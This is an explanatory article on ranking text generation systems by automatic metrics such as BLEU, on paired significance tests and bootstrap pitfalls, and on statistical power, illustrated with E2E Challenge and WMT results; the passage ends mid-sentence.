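# Comparing text generation systems on automatic metrics: significance tests, output similarity and what a ranking shows

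## What is compared when generation systems are ranked by automatic scores?

Natural language generation is the production of text in a human language by a computer program. Some systems start from another text, as in translation and summarisation, while others turn structured data into sentences. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022), in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, group these tasks as conditional generation because in each an input supplies the information that the text has to convey. But the input does not fix the wording. One French sentence has many good English translations, so an evaluator cannot compare two translation programs simply by counting right answers.

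Evaluators often compare text generation systems in a *shared task*, a competition in which every team runs its system on the same test inputs and the organisers score the outputs. The Conference on Machine Translation has run the best-known series since 2006. For its latest round, WMT (2026) scheduled the release of the test documents for 18 June and gave teams until 2 July to return their translations. Organisers have usually scored outputs by comparing them with a *reference*, a text written for the same input, in most cases by a person. Most automatic metrics are based on the assumption that an output closer to the reference is better.

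The E2E NLG Challenge, whose results appeared between 2018 and 2020, set a narrower problem than translation. "E2E" stands for end-to-end, meaning that a system learns from pairs of data and text in which nobody has marked which words express which fact. The input is a short list of facts about a restaurant, and the system has to write a description. For a cheap place called The Wrestlers with a customer rating of 1 out of 5, one human writer produced "The Wrestlers offers competitive prices, but isn't rated highly by customers." *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, Novikova and Rieser, 2019) reports that crowd workers wrote about 51,000 such texts for some 6,000 inputs. The organisers kept back 630 inputs, with 4,693 references, as a test set. None of these inputs occurs in the training data, and they are somewhat harder, averaging 6.9 facts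 each against 5.5 for the training inputs.

Seventeen institutions sent in 62 submissions. Each team named one or two as primary, which left 20 systems for the full comparison, plus TGen, a neural baseline supplied by the organisers. Twelve of the 20 used the sequence-to-sequence design, in which one part of a neural network reads the input and another writes the text piece by piece. Three learned from the data in other ways, and five used hand-written rules or templates. The organisers also compared how complex the systems' sentences were, how similar their outputs were and how people ranked them, so the challenge offers an unusually full record of a single set of outputs.

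### Three families of metric

A *word-overlap metric* counts the words or characters that an output shares with a reference. The most common one, BLEU, dates from 2002. As an example, one E2E test input describes Cotto, a coffee shop near The Bakers. The reference here is "Cotto is a coffee shop located near The Bakers.", an output from a system called TR2 that a crowd worker ranked first of five for this input. Another system, Sheff2, wrote "Cotto is a pub near The Bakers."

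BLEU normally counts the full stop as a word, so this output has eight words, and seven of them also occur in the reference. It has seven pairs of neighbouring words, of which five match. Three of its six triples match, and so does one of its five quadruples, "near The Bakers" with the full stop. BLEU takes the geometric mean of the four proportions, which is the fourth root of their product:

(7/8 × 5/7 × 3/6 × 1/5)^(1/4) = 0.5

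Precision alone would reward very short outputs that match the reference. BLEU therefore applies a brevity penalty. If the output has c words and the reference has r, and c is smaller than r, the score is multiplied by exp(1 − r/c). Here that is exp(1 − 10/8), or 0.78, and the final BLEU is 0.39. With several references, a word sequence may match any of them, but a repeated sequence counts at most as many times as it occurs in any one reference.

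A third system, Gong, wrote "Cotto is a place near The Bakers." Its BLEU against the same reference is also 0.39, because BLEU treats the vague "place" and the false "pub" alike, as one word that doesn't match.

The E2E organisers used four other word-overlap metrics besides BLEU. NIST gives more weight to rare word sequences. METEOR aligns single words, including words that share a stem or are synonyms. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. CIDEr measures the similarity of weighted counts of word sequences.

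A *learned metric* is a model trained to predict the ratings people gave to a set of outputs. COMET and MetricX, both common in translation research, are learned metrics, and COMET's standard version reads the source sentence as well as the output and the reference. Such metrics can recognise a good paraphrase that shares few words with the reference. But Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2024), in *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, point out that developers train them on a few dozen languages, or hundreds at best, out of almost 7,000.

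An *LLM judge* is a large language model that an evaluator prompts to rate an output or to choose between two. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), for instance, the researchers gave Google's Gemini-3-Flash the source text, the instruction for the translator and the translation. The model returned a quality rating, a score for how well the translation suited its audience, and a flag for output in the wrong language or no translation at all. The model needed no reference translation, and supplying one hardly changed its agreement with human raters. This matters particularly for translation contests such as WMT, which announced that many language pairs in 2026 would have no human reference.

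Newer families of metrics have not displaced the older one. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) had language models extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers published at four conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 95% of the papers used automatic metrics. The share using LLM judges rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, while the share using human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. In translation, BLEU is still the most used metric, and COMET has been second since 2022. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between learned metrics and LLM judges is blurry, so the figures for judges are approximate.

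### From one output to a whole system

A *segment score* is for one output, and a *system score* is for everything a system wrote for the test set. Rankings use system scores, which for learned metrics and LLM judges are usually the means of the segment scores. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), an LLM judge scored 26,885 translations one by one, and the researchers ranked the systems by their mean scores. A final checking step changed 2,726 of the scores, about 10%, but left the ranking almost unchanged. Scattered errors tend to cancel out when scores are averaged, but averaging will not remove the error if a judge is consistently too lenient towards one system's style.

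BLEU works differently, because its system score is not a mean. The standard procedure pools the counts from all the sentences and divides once. Cavalin and colleagues explain the consequence with a simplified BLEU, in which sentence i has mᵢ matches among wᵢ word sequences:

- corpus score = (m₁ + … + mₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)
- mean of sentence scores = (m₁/w₁ + … + mₙ/wₙ) / n

The corpus score weights sentences by length, whereas the mean of the sentence scores weights them equally. Suppose a system matches 7 of 8 words in a short sentence and 16 of 32 in a long one. The mean of the two sentence scores is 0.69, but the corpus score is 23/40, or 0.58. Full BLEU adds another difference, because a sentence with no matching quadruple scores zero on its own unless the software smooths the count. The Cotto example, also without smoothing, would score zero if the full stops were left out. In a pooled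 count, such a sentence lowers the total only a little.

Cavalin and colleagues also tried to measure the discrepancy on 492 sets of outputs from WMT's 2023 metrics task, and found a correlation of only 0.48 between corpus BLEU and the mean of sentence BLEU scores. That figure is doubtful because of another of their results. They computed corpus BLEU on 1,000 random resamples of each test set, and the average should be close to the corpus BLEU of the full set. It was 0.43 against 0.29, and it correlated almost perfectly with the mean of sentence scores. A scoring script that read only one sentence from each set would produce a pattern like this. Their algebra is still sound, and it matters in practice because only one of the 345 papers they inspected averaged BLEU over sentences.

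### The E2E scores

Dušek and colleagues combined the five word-overlap scores into one normalised average per system. Dividing NIST and CIDEr by ten, to bring them into the range from 0 to 1, and then averaging all five scores reproduces the published averages. The table shows the five scores rounded to three decimals.

| System | Normalised average | BLEU | NIST | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
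| TGen (baseline) | 0.5754 | 0.659 | 8.609 | 0.448 | 0.685 | 2.234 |
| Slug | 0.5744 | 0.662 | 8.613 | 0.445 | 0.677 | 2.262 |
| TNT1 | 0.5729 | 0.656 | 8.511 | 0.452 | 0.684 | 2.218 |
| NLE | 0.5696 | 0.653 | 8.530 | 0.444 | 0.683 | 2.154 |
| FORGe1 (last of 21) | 0.4231 | 0.421 | 6.514 | 0.369 | 0.544 | 1.311 |

No primary system beat the baseline, TGen, on the average score, but TGen led Slug by only 0.0010 and TNT1 by 0.0025, while the top and bottom systems were 0.1523 apart. Slug scored higher than TGen on three of the five metrics, and TGen's lead came mostly from ROUGE-L. Slug would have ranked first if the organisers had scaled CIDEr by dividing it by three instead of ten. TNT1 is TGen trained on augmented data, and the two often produced identical descriptions.

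### What would make such a gap real

An evaluator may want to know whether the gap would recur on new test items. The 630 inputs are a sample of all the restaurant descriptions that one could ask for, and a different 630 would have given slightly different scores. A significance test starts from a *null hypothesis* that there is no difference, which here means that neither TGen nor Slug has an advantage across the whole range of such inputs. The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a gap at least as large as the one observed. Suppose that one system scores higher than another on nine inputs out of ten. If each system were equally likely to score higher on every input, the probability of a split at least that lopsided, in either direction, would be 22/1,024, so p is about 0.02. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below 0.05. A p-value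 of 0.02 does not mean that there is a 2% chance that the systems are equal. A large p-value does not show that they are equal either, since the test set may be too small to tell.

A *confidence interval* is a range of plausible values for the true gap. A method for computing 95% intervals should capture the true gap in about 95 of 100 repetitions with fresh samples. If the interval for TGen's lead over Slug ran from −0.004 to +0.006, the data would be compatible with a small advantage for either system. The *effect size* is the size of the gap, in points of the metric or relative to the spread of the scores. Researchers need to report it separately, because with enough test items even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant.

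A gap between two systems that would hold up on new test items could still disappear if the teams retrained their systems. Training a neural network involves chance, in the starting values of its parameters and in the order of the examples. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that these factors, along with the sampling of the data and the settings of the training procedure, markedly change benchmark results. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports training runs that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes those chance events. On its benchmark of 1,000 items, the sampling error was ±3.4 percentage points, and the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. The ratio will differ between projects, but a larger test set reduces only the sampling error. The E2E teams submitted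 one fixed set of outputs per system, so no calculation on those outputs can show whether a retrained TGen would still lead Slug. The same problem arises without retraining when a language model picks its words partly at random, since each run then gives a new text.

Finally, people may not see a difference in automatic scores as a difference in quality, and more test items or training runs cannot settle this because the metric itself is in question. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), published before the human ranking, warned that its automatic ranking might favour systems that generate many candidate translations and keep the one that an automatic quality estimate, or a comparison among the candidates, puts first. Such systems may be selecting for the properties that the ranking metrics reward. The paper added that the human ranking would supersede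 the automatic one. For 2026, WMT dropped the preliminary ranking and planned to have people judge every system except obviously broken ones. In the E2E Challenge, crowd workers placed Slug alone at the top for overall quality, ahead of the baseline that had beaten it by 0.0010.

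## How do evaluators test whether one system's score is really higher?

Suppose systems A and B each produce outputs for the same eight inputs, and a metric scores every output. A's score minus B's on each input is +4, +1, −2, +3, 0, +5, −1 and +2, so A leads by 12 points in total, or 1.5 per input. To calculate a p-value for this lead, an evaluator works out how often chance would produce a lead of 12 or more if neither system had an advantage. Evaluators can do this in several ways, which do not all suit the same metrics.

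Evaluators usually use *paired tests*, which compare two systems item by item on the same inputs. Some inputs are much harder than others, and pairing removes most of that variation because a hard input lowers both scores. Koehn (2004), in *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation*, scored a Spanish-to-English system on 100 samples of 300 sentences each. Its BLEU score ranged from 27 to 31 out of 100. A Danish-to-English system scored only 2.0 points lower overall, a gap smaller than that range. But on the same 100 samples, the Danish system scored higher only once, by 0.07 points.

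### Swapping the outputs at random

If A and B were equally good, chance would determine which system wrote which output. Swapping the two outputs for a segment reverses the sign of their score difference, so +4 becomes −4. Eight segments give 2⁸ = 256 ways of swapping or not swapping. The scores tie on one segment, where a swap changes nothing, so the 256 ways reduce to 128 equally likely patterns of plus and minus signs.

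The evaluator now counts the patterns in which A leads by at least 12. Without their signs, the differences add up to 18. If the negative ones add up to N, A's lead is 18 − 2N, which is 12 or more when N is at most 3. The non-zero differences have the sizes 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which gives these possibilities:

- N = 0: no negative differences (1 pattern)
- N = 1: either of the 1s (2 patterns)
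- N = 2: either of the 2s, or both 1s (3 patterns)
- N = 3: the 3, or a 1 together with a 2 (5 patterns)

That makes 11 patterns out of 128, so p is 0.086. This p-value is *one-sided*, because it counts only leads for A. A *two-sided* p-value also counts the patterns in which B leads by 12 or more, which gives 22/128, or 0.172. Neither is below 0.05. The two-sided value is safer unless the evaluator decided in advance which system to test for an advantage.

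A test set of 2,000 segments has more than 10⁶⁰⁰ patterns, too many to list, so software draws a large random sample of them. This method is called *approximate randomization*. *On Some Pitfalls in Automatic Evaluation and Significance Testing for MT* (Riezler and Maxwell, 2005) recommended it for translation research. The paper's p-value is (c + 1)/(R + 1), where R is the number of random patterns drawn and c is the number that give a gap at least as large as the real one. The added 1 stands for the real pattern and keeps the p-value above zero.

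### The Wilcoxon and t-tests

The *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* replaces the differences with their ranks. In the example, the evaluator drops the tie and ranks the other seven differences by size. The two 1s share the rank 1.5, the two 2s share 3.5, and the 3, 4 and 5 get ranks 5, 6 and 7. The ranks of the positive differences add up to 23, and those of the negative differences add up to 5. Of the 128 sign patterns, 11 give a negative rank sum of 5 or less, so the p-value is again 0.086. It would stay the same if the largest difference were +50 instead of +5, because the ranks would not change.

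The null hypothesis of the Wilcoxon test is that the score differences are symmetric around zero, which is not the same as their average being zero. A system that wins narrowly on most segments and loses badly on a few can do better on the Wilcoxon test and still have the lower average score. The *sign test* ignores the size of the differences and counts only wins. A won five of the seven segments that were not ties, so the one-sided p-value is the chance of at least five heads in seven fair coin tosses, which is 29/128, or 0.227.

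The *paired t-test* compares the average difference with the amount by which that average would typically vary from one sample of segments to another:

t = average difference / (s / √n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of segments. In the example the average is 1.5 and s is 2.45, so t is 1.5/0.87, or 1.73. With eight segments, the two-sided p-value is 0.127. The test assumes that the average difference is approximately normally distributed, which is usually reasonable with hundreds of segments but doubtful with eight. The test is also sensitive to extreme values. Changing the +5 to +50 raises A's lead from 12 points to 57, but the p-value rises to 0.29 because the standard deviation grows faster than the average.

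### Scores that are not averages

The t-test and the Wilcoxon test need one score per segment. They suit learned metrics and LLM judges, but not corpus BLEU, which is calculated from counts pooled across all segments rather than by averaging segment scores.

A t-test on sentence-level BLEU scores instead compares the systems' mean sentence scores, which can favour one system while the published corpus score favours the other. Suppose again that a system matches 7 of 8 words in a short sentence and 16 of 32 in a long one, and that a rival matches 5 of 8 and 20 of 32. The first system has the higher mean sentence score, 0.69 to 0.63, but the rival has the higher pooled score, with 25 of 40 words against 23 of 40.

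Random swapping still works for corpus BLEU, because the evaluator can swap counts instead of scores. For each output, the program stores the number of matching word sequences and the total number of sequences at each of the four lengths BLEU uses, plus the lengths of the output and the reference. For each input, it randomly decides whether to swap these ten numbers between the systems, then adds them up over the whole test set and computes corpus BLEU for both. The same procedure works for any metric that can be computed from stored counts. For a metric that is an average, it is equivalent to randomly flipping the signs of the differences between the two systems' scores.

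*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Testing Statistical Significance in Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2018) recommends a t-test only when the distribution of the score difference is known, for example when it is approximately normal. Otherwise it recommends random swapping or the bootstrap. It reserves the Wilcoxon and sign tests for data sets so large that resampling takes too long, because these tests discard information about the size of the differences and so have less *power*, meaning a lower chance of detecting a real difference.

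### The paired bootstrap

Koehn's solution for BLEU was the *paired bootstrap*. It imitates the drawing of new test sets by drawing from the one that the evaluator has:

1. From a test set of n segments, draw n at random, putting each one back before the next draw. Some segments come up several times and others not at all.
2. Compute both systems' scores on this resample and record the difference.
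3. Repeat this 1,000 times or more.

The middle 95% of the recorded score differences form a confidence interval for the gap between the two systems. Koehn instead concluded that one system was better at the 95% level if it scored higher in at least 95% of the resamples.

The eight differences in the example are the whole numbers from −2 to 5, so A's lead can be calculated for all 8⁸ (16.8 million) resamples. It is positive in 96.2% of them. By Koehn's rule A is significantly better, although random swapping gave a one-sided p-value of 0.086.

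A p-value should be calculated from gaps that centre on zero, as they would under the null hypothesis. But the resamples come from a test set on which A won by 12, so their average lead is also 12. Counting the resamples with a lead of 12 or more therefore gives 53%, and the same method would give about half for any pair of systems, however large the gap.

To correct this, evaluators subtract the observed gap, δ, from every resampled gap, δ*, which moves the centre of the distribution to zero. The one-sided p-value is then the proportion of resamples in which δ* − δ ≥ δ. This is the same as δ* ≥ 2δ, so the program can count the resamples in which the lead is at least twice the one observed. *An Empirical Investigation of Statistical Significance in NLP* (Berg-Kirkpatrick, Burkett and Klein, 2012) uses the test in this form. In the example, A leads by 24 or more in 3.8% of resamples. The same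 number of resamples give a lead of zero or less, because the distribution is symmetric around 12. This is why Koehn's method, which counts wins without shifting the gaps, usually gives nearly the same answer on large test sets.

| Test on the eight differences | One-sided p | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| Sign test | 0.227 | 0.453 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | 0.086 | 0.172 |
| Random swapping | 0.086 | 0.172 |
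| Paired t-test | 0.063 | 0.127 |
| Paired bootstrap, shifted | 0.038 | 0.075 |

The bootstrap gives the smallest p-value because it measures the spread of the differences around their average of 1.5, whereas random swapping measures it around zero. The variance of the total lead is therefore 42 under the bootstrap and 60 under random swapping. This difference in variance hardly matters on a test set of normal size, where the average difference is tiny compared with the spread. Dror and colleagues warn against using the bootstrap on small test sets, and eight segments are far too few.

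All these tests also assume that segments are independent, but sentences from the same document are not. When Koehn used blocks of 300 consecutive sentences, the Spanish system's BLEU ranged from 21 to 37, compared with 27 to 31 when he spread the 300 sentences across the corpus. Dror and colleagues list this dependence as an unsolved problem. One partial remedy is to resample or swap whole documents, which gives fewer units to test but makes them closer to independent.

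### How the tests perform in experiments

Koehn checked the bootstrap on translation systems, treating their BLEU scores on 30,000 sentences as the true scores. He trained the same translation method on ten different source languages, always with English as the target, and tested it on sentences that existed in all the languages. He then compared nine pairs of systems on 100 samples of 300 sentences. When the true gap was 2.4 BLEU points or more, the bootstrap identified the better system at the 95% level in 91 to 100 of the samples. For gaps between 1.5 and 2.1 points, it did so in 48 to 68. For a gap of 0.5 points, it picked the better system in 12 samples and the worse one in one.

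Over all pairs and sample sizes, 394 conclusions had a significance level between 95% and 97.9%, and 98% of those were correct, so the bootstrap usually identified the better system. But the systems in every pair really did differ, so the experiment could not measure how often the bootstrap finds a difference between equal systems (a false positive, or type I error).

Riezler and Maxwell built six variants of a translation system that differed only in redundant components, and treated them as equally good. They tested the difference in NIST score between the first variant and each of the others, using approximate randomization and a bootstrap. The bootstrap p-values were about half as large as those from approximate randomization, and Riezler and Maxwell concluded that the bootstrap was more prone to false positives.

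| Compared with variant 1 | Variant 2 | Variant 3 | Variant 4 | Variant 5 | Variant 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in NIST | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 0.028 | 0.036 |
| p, approximate randomization | 0.03 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.079 | 0.028 |
| p, bootstrap | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.028 | 0.039 | 0.013 |
| p, bootstrap, doubled | 0.028 | 0.026 | 0.056 | 0.078 | 0.026 |

Graham, Mathur and Baldwin raised the objection in the last row nine years later, in *Randomized Significance Tests in Machine Translation* (2014). The published bootstrap procedure takes the absolute value of each resampled gap *before* subtracting the average, so it counts large gaps in only one direction. This makes it in effect a one-sided test, while the randomization procedure was two-sided. Doubling the bootstrap p-values makes the comparison fair, and the two tests then agree almost perfectly.

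Another weakness of the experiment is that even approximate randomization gave p-values below 0.05 in three of the five comparisons. Either the variants really differed in NIST score or both tests gave false positives, and five comparisons that all involve the same variant are too few to tell which.

Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues used outputs from public competitions to study how large a gap between two systems' scores must be to be significant under the bootstrap. They compared every pair of the 58 summarisation systems in a 2008 contest. Among the borderline pairs, with p-values between 0.04 and 0.06, 95% had a gap of less than 1.10 ROUGE points, so a larger gap on that test set would probably be significant. Notes on the paper from ÚFAL at Charles University in Prague also list thresholds for translation. On a German-to-English test set of 2,034 sentences, the threshold was 0.37 BLEU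 points for unrelated systems and 0.28 for related ones, whose outputs are more alike. Each threshold applies only to its own test set, and a larger test set would lower it.

One study tested how often the system that wins with a p-value near 0.05 is really better. It generated many versions of a parser, a program that analyses the grammatical structure of sentences, and treated the 24,000 sentences of the Brown corpus as the whole of English. It then compared the parsers on test sets of 1,600 sentences drawn from that corpus. In 942 comparisons p was between 0.04 and 0.06, and in 92% of these the winner was also the better parser on the full corpus.

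The winner on one test set was much less likely to win again when the new sentences came from a different source. Of 58 pairs with borderline p-values on one section of a *Wall Street Journal* corpus, 83% and 71% had the same winner on two other sections, but only 48% did on the Brown corpus. O'Connor (2018) uses the experiment in the lecture slides *Statistical Testing in NLP (II)* to warn that significant results may not transfer between domains. A p-value applies to new inputs of the same kind as the test set, and may provide no information about how the systems compare on other kinds of text.

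Graham and colleagues compared the tests with human judgement. They used the systems from WMT's 2012 contest, 12 for Spanish to English (66 pairs) and 11 for English to Spanish (55 pairs). They collected 82,100 judgements of adequacy (whether a translation conveys the meaning) and 62,400 of fluency through the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. They filtered out unreliable workers and standardised each person's scores to allow for strict and lenient judges. They counted one system as better than another if its adequacy scores were significantly higher, and used fluency when adequacy did not separate the two.

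They then ran approximate randomization and two versions of the bootstrap, one with the shift and one in Koehn's style, on scores from BLEU, NIST, METEOR and TER, a metric that counts the edits needed to turn an output into the reference. At the 0.05 level, the three tests gave the same conclusions for every metric in both directions. At 0.001, they disagreed on at most two of the 66 system pairs. Smucker, Allan and Carterette (2007) had found similarly little practical difference between randomization, bootstrap and t-tests in comparisons of search engines. The choice among the randomized tests therefore matters little, provided the software implements them correctly and the test set is not tiny.

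For Spanish to English, the conclusions from automatic scores matched those from human judgments for 52 to 54 of the 66 system pairs, or about 80%. For English to Spanish, they matched for only 31 to 34 of 55. The best combination there, BLEU with any of the tests, reached 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 48% to 75%. The intervals for all the combinations included 50%, so 55 pairs were too few to show an advantage over a coin toss, especially since each system appears in ten of them. Graham and colleagues went further than this evidence allows when they called the tests effectively no better than a coin toss. Still, an accuracy of around 60% is poor, and a different significance test would not have improved it because the metrics were at fault.

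### What sacreBLEU computes

sacreBLEU is a program that calculates BLEU, TER and chrF, a metric based on matching sequences of characters. It offers both main tests for corpus scores. The paired bootstrap uses 1,000 resamples by default and also prints confidence intervals, and approximate randomization uses 10,000 trials. The program compares each system with a baseline that the user puts first in the list, and marks p-values below 0.05 with a star. With these defaults the smallest p-values that it can print are about 0.001 for the bootstrap and 0.0001 for randomization.

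In the documentation's example from the 2017 English-to-German contest, the baseline has a BLEU of 26.6 and the system online-B has 26.7. The bootstrap gives p = 0.3077 for this gap, while approximate randomization gives p = 0.8066. These values differ widely even though both tests are meant to assess the same gap on the same sentences, and Graham and colleagues found hardly any difference between the methods.

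The discrepancy probably comes from the formula. According to its documentation, sacreBLEU's bootstrap gives the same results as *bootstrap-hypothesis-difference-significance.pl*, a script from the older translation toolkit Moses. According to a note in the script's header, its developer changed the algorithm in 2008 to follow Riezler and Maxwell. The script takes the absolute values of the resampled gaps, subtracts their average and counts how many of the results are at least as large as the real gap. Graham and colleagues objected to this procedure.

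We can estimate the effect by assuming that the resampled gaps follow a normal distribution. A two-sided p-value of 0.8066 then means that the gap is about a quarter of its standard error. For that gap, the Moses formula gives p ≈ 0.30, very close to the 0.3077 in the example. For two systems with equal scores, the formula gives about 0.42, although a two-sided p-value should be 1. Near the usual threshold, it gives about half the two-sided value, so a true p of 0.10 comes out at 0.046 and is starred as significant.

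Researchers who use the bootstrap option with a threshold of 0.05 apply a looser standard than those who use approximate randomization. The program's documentation repeats the older claim that approximate randomization is in theory more accurate about false positives. Approximate randomization is the better choice for a two-sided test, but mostly because of how the program calculates the bootstrap p-value.

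The program's description of its null hypothesis, that the two sets of translations come from essentially the same underlying process, is also too broad. In *Statistical significance testing*, the blogger bricksdont (2020) ran a paired bootstrap on two translation models that differed only in their random seed and got p = 0.03. Both models came from the same process in the ordinary sense, but the test accounts only for variation in the test sentences, not between training runs.

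### How often researchers test

Dror and colleagues read the long papers from the 2017 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main conference. Of the 180 papers with experiments, 63 reported a significance test, but 21 of those did not name the test. Of the 42 that did, six used an unsuitable one, such as a t-test on a score that is not an average. The t-test was the most common, used in 17 papers, and six papers used the bootstrap. In the association's journal, 18 of 33 experimental papers reported a test.

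In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) annotated 769 machine translation papers published at ACL conferences from 2010 to 2020. The share that tested whether differences between metric scores were statistically significant was highest in 2011, at 65.0%, and dropped sharply after 2016. Almost 99% of the papers used BLEU, and in 2019 and 2020 about 82% used no other metric and no human evaluation.

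One reason for the decline may be that researchers increasingly copied rival systems' scores from earlier publications instead of running those systems. Nearly 40% of the 2019 and 2020 papers did so, but the practice was rare before 2015. A paired test needs both systems' outputs, which copied scores don't include.

It is harder to establish whether practice has improved since then. In *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 papers from 2023. They recorded which metrics the papers used, why, and whether the results agreed with human evaluation, but not whether the papers tested for significance. Nearly 64% of the papers using BLEU gave no details of the implementation, so a reader who wanted to run a significance test would have to guess how the researchers had computed the score.

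According to Marie and colleagues, many translation papers judged whether a gap was significant by its size. They showed why this is unsafe with the output of a Japanese-to-English system that had a BLEU of 25.5. When they replaced one sentence with a single token repeated 10,000 times, BLEU fell to 18.7. A paired bootstrap found no significant difference between the two versions, because about 37% of resamples leave out the altered sentence and the versions then tie. Random swapping would give p = 1, because every arrangement has the same 6.8-point gap in one direction or the other.

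## What can a test on a single test set miss?

In the eight-segment example, A's lead of 1.5 points per input was not significant in any two-sided test. A test on so few segments would usually miss a real gap of that size. A test on one set of scores also does not account for some kinds of variation, such as the effect of using another judge.

### The smallest gap that a test can detect

The paired t-test divides the average difference by its *standard error*, s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of items. With a few hundred items, the average difference is approximately normally distributed, and it is significant in a two-sided test at the 5% level when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero.

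If the true gap is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed gap will pass that threshold on only half of all test sets, so the power is 50%. Researchers usually want at least 80%. In a normal distribution, 80% of the values lie above a point 0.84 standard deviations below the mean. The true gap therefore has to be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, which is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors from zero:

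smallest detectable gap ≈ 2.8 × s / √n

Halving this gap takes four times as many items. The gap also shrinks if s is smaller, and s depends on the correlation r between the two systems' scores. The correlation is 1 if the scores rise and fall together perfectly from item to item, and 0 if they are unrelated. If a and b are the standard deviations of the two systems' scores, then

s² = a² + b² − 2rab

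When a and b are equal, this simplifies to s = a√(2(1 − r)). Suppose that a metric runs from 0 to 100, the test set has 400 items, and each system's scores have a standard deviation of 20:

| Correlation | s | Standard error | Smallest significant gap | Smallest detectable gap (80% power) | Items needed to detect 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.3 | 1.41 | 2.77 | 3.96 | 6,280 |
| 0.5 | 20.0 | 1.00 | 1.96 | 2.80 | 3,140 |
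| 0.9 | 8.9 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 1.25 | 628 |
| 0.99 | 2.8 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 63 |

If the two systems' scores have a correlation of 0.9, the test will usually detect a gap of 1.25 points, a sixteenth of the scores' standard deviation. Correlations this high are likely when one system is a slightly modified version of the other, as TNT1 was of TGen. The difference between such systems can be statistically significant but too small for any reader to notice.

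One remedy is to test whether the gap exceeds a margin fixed in advance, rather than zero. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) call this an indifference margin in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, and use two percentage points of accuracy as an example. The observed gap of 1.25 in the table's third row has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 to 2.1, so the true gap is clearly above zero but may be below one point. The margin has to come from knowledge of how large a score difference matters in practice.

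Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied the same calculation to tests of language models. In Miller's example, scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, so each system's variance (the square of the standard deviation) is 1/12, and the correlation is 0.5. With equal variances and that correlation, the differences between the systems' scores also have a variance of 1/12, so detecting a gap of 3 percentage points takes 727 questions. Miller gives 969 because the paper mistakenly puts the variance of the differences at 1/9.

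Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for new evaluations, but that can be too few in the common case where answers are scored as right or wrong. The variance of one model's scores is then p(1 − p), where p is its accuracy. At 50% accuracy the variance is 1/4, and detecting the same 3-point gap takes about 2,180 questions.

A correlation of 0.5 is a realistic assumption for such tests. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models on benchmarks with right or wrong answers. The variance of the paired differences was usually close to the variance of a single model's scores, as the formula gives when r is 0.5. At that correlation, the smallest detectable gap between models near 50% accuracy is about 6 points on 500 questions and 15 points on 89.

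### Low power and exaggerated gaps

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, estimated power by simulation. They assumed a true gap between two models, simulated thousands of test sets and counted how often a significance test detected the gap. In one example, a new model and an older one have the same outcome on 90% of 500 items. The new model alone is right on 6% and the older one alone on 4%, so the true gap is 2 points. The test detected this gap in only about 25% of the simulations. With 2,000 items, it did so in nearly 80%.

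Low power also tends to exaggerate the gaps that reach significance. With 500 items in this example, a gap must be roughly 3 points to be significant, so a true gap of 2 points reaches significance only when chance enlarges it. The significant gaps averaged 1.9 times the true gap with 500 items and 1.1 times with 2,000. If researchers mainly publish significant results, many published improvements will shrink on new test sets. A significant gap can even favour the wrong system, as one did in Koehn's experiment.

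Card and colleagues then examined GLUE, a set of English language-understanding tasks. For each task, they compared the smallest detectable gap over the best model of May 2020 with the average gain in papers that claimed a new record. The three smallest test sets could not reliably detect gains of the usual size:

| Task | Test items | Smallest detectable gain (points) | Average claimed gain (points) |
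|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 |

Most of the papers reported no significance test. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the improvements came from comparisons with adequate power, and that about 51% would have been significant.

Corpus BLEU needs a different simulation because it is not an average over sentences. Card and colleagues took four pairs of English-to-German systems and measured how much the BLEU gap changed when they swapped the two systems' outputs for a single sentence. They fitted a distribution to these changes and drew simulated test sets from it. With 2,000 sentences, a typical test set size in translation, the significance test detected a gap of 1 BLEU point about 75% of the time. Human evaluation was no better at detecting differences. The most common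 design at a major 2019 conference had three people rate each of 100 items. If ratings vary as much as they did in most of the data sets the researchers examined, this design reliably detects only gaps of at least a fifth of the rating scale.

### Training runs

The formula for the smallest detectable gap treats each system as fixed, but retraining a system produces a slightly different one. In *Better Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Machine Translation*, Clark, Dyer and colleagues (2011) measured how much this matters for statistical translation systems, the generation before neural ones. An optimizer tuned the weights of each system's components to maximise BLEU on a development set. Its search was partly random, so each run ended with different weights. The researchers ran the optimizer 300 times for each of two Chinese-to-English systems and 50 times for each of two German-to-English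 systems.

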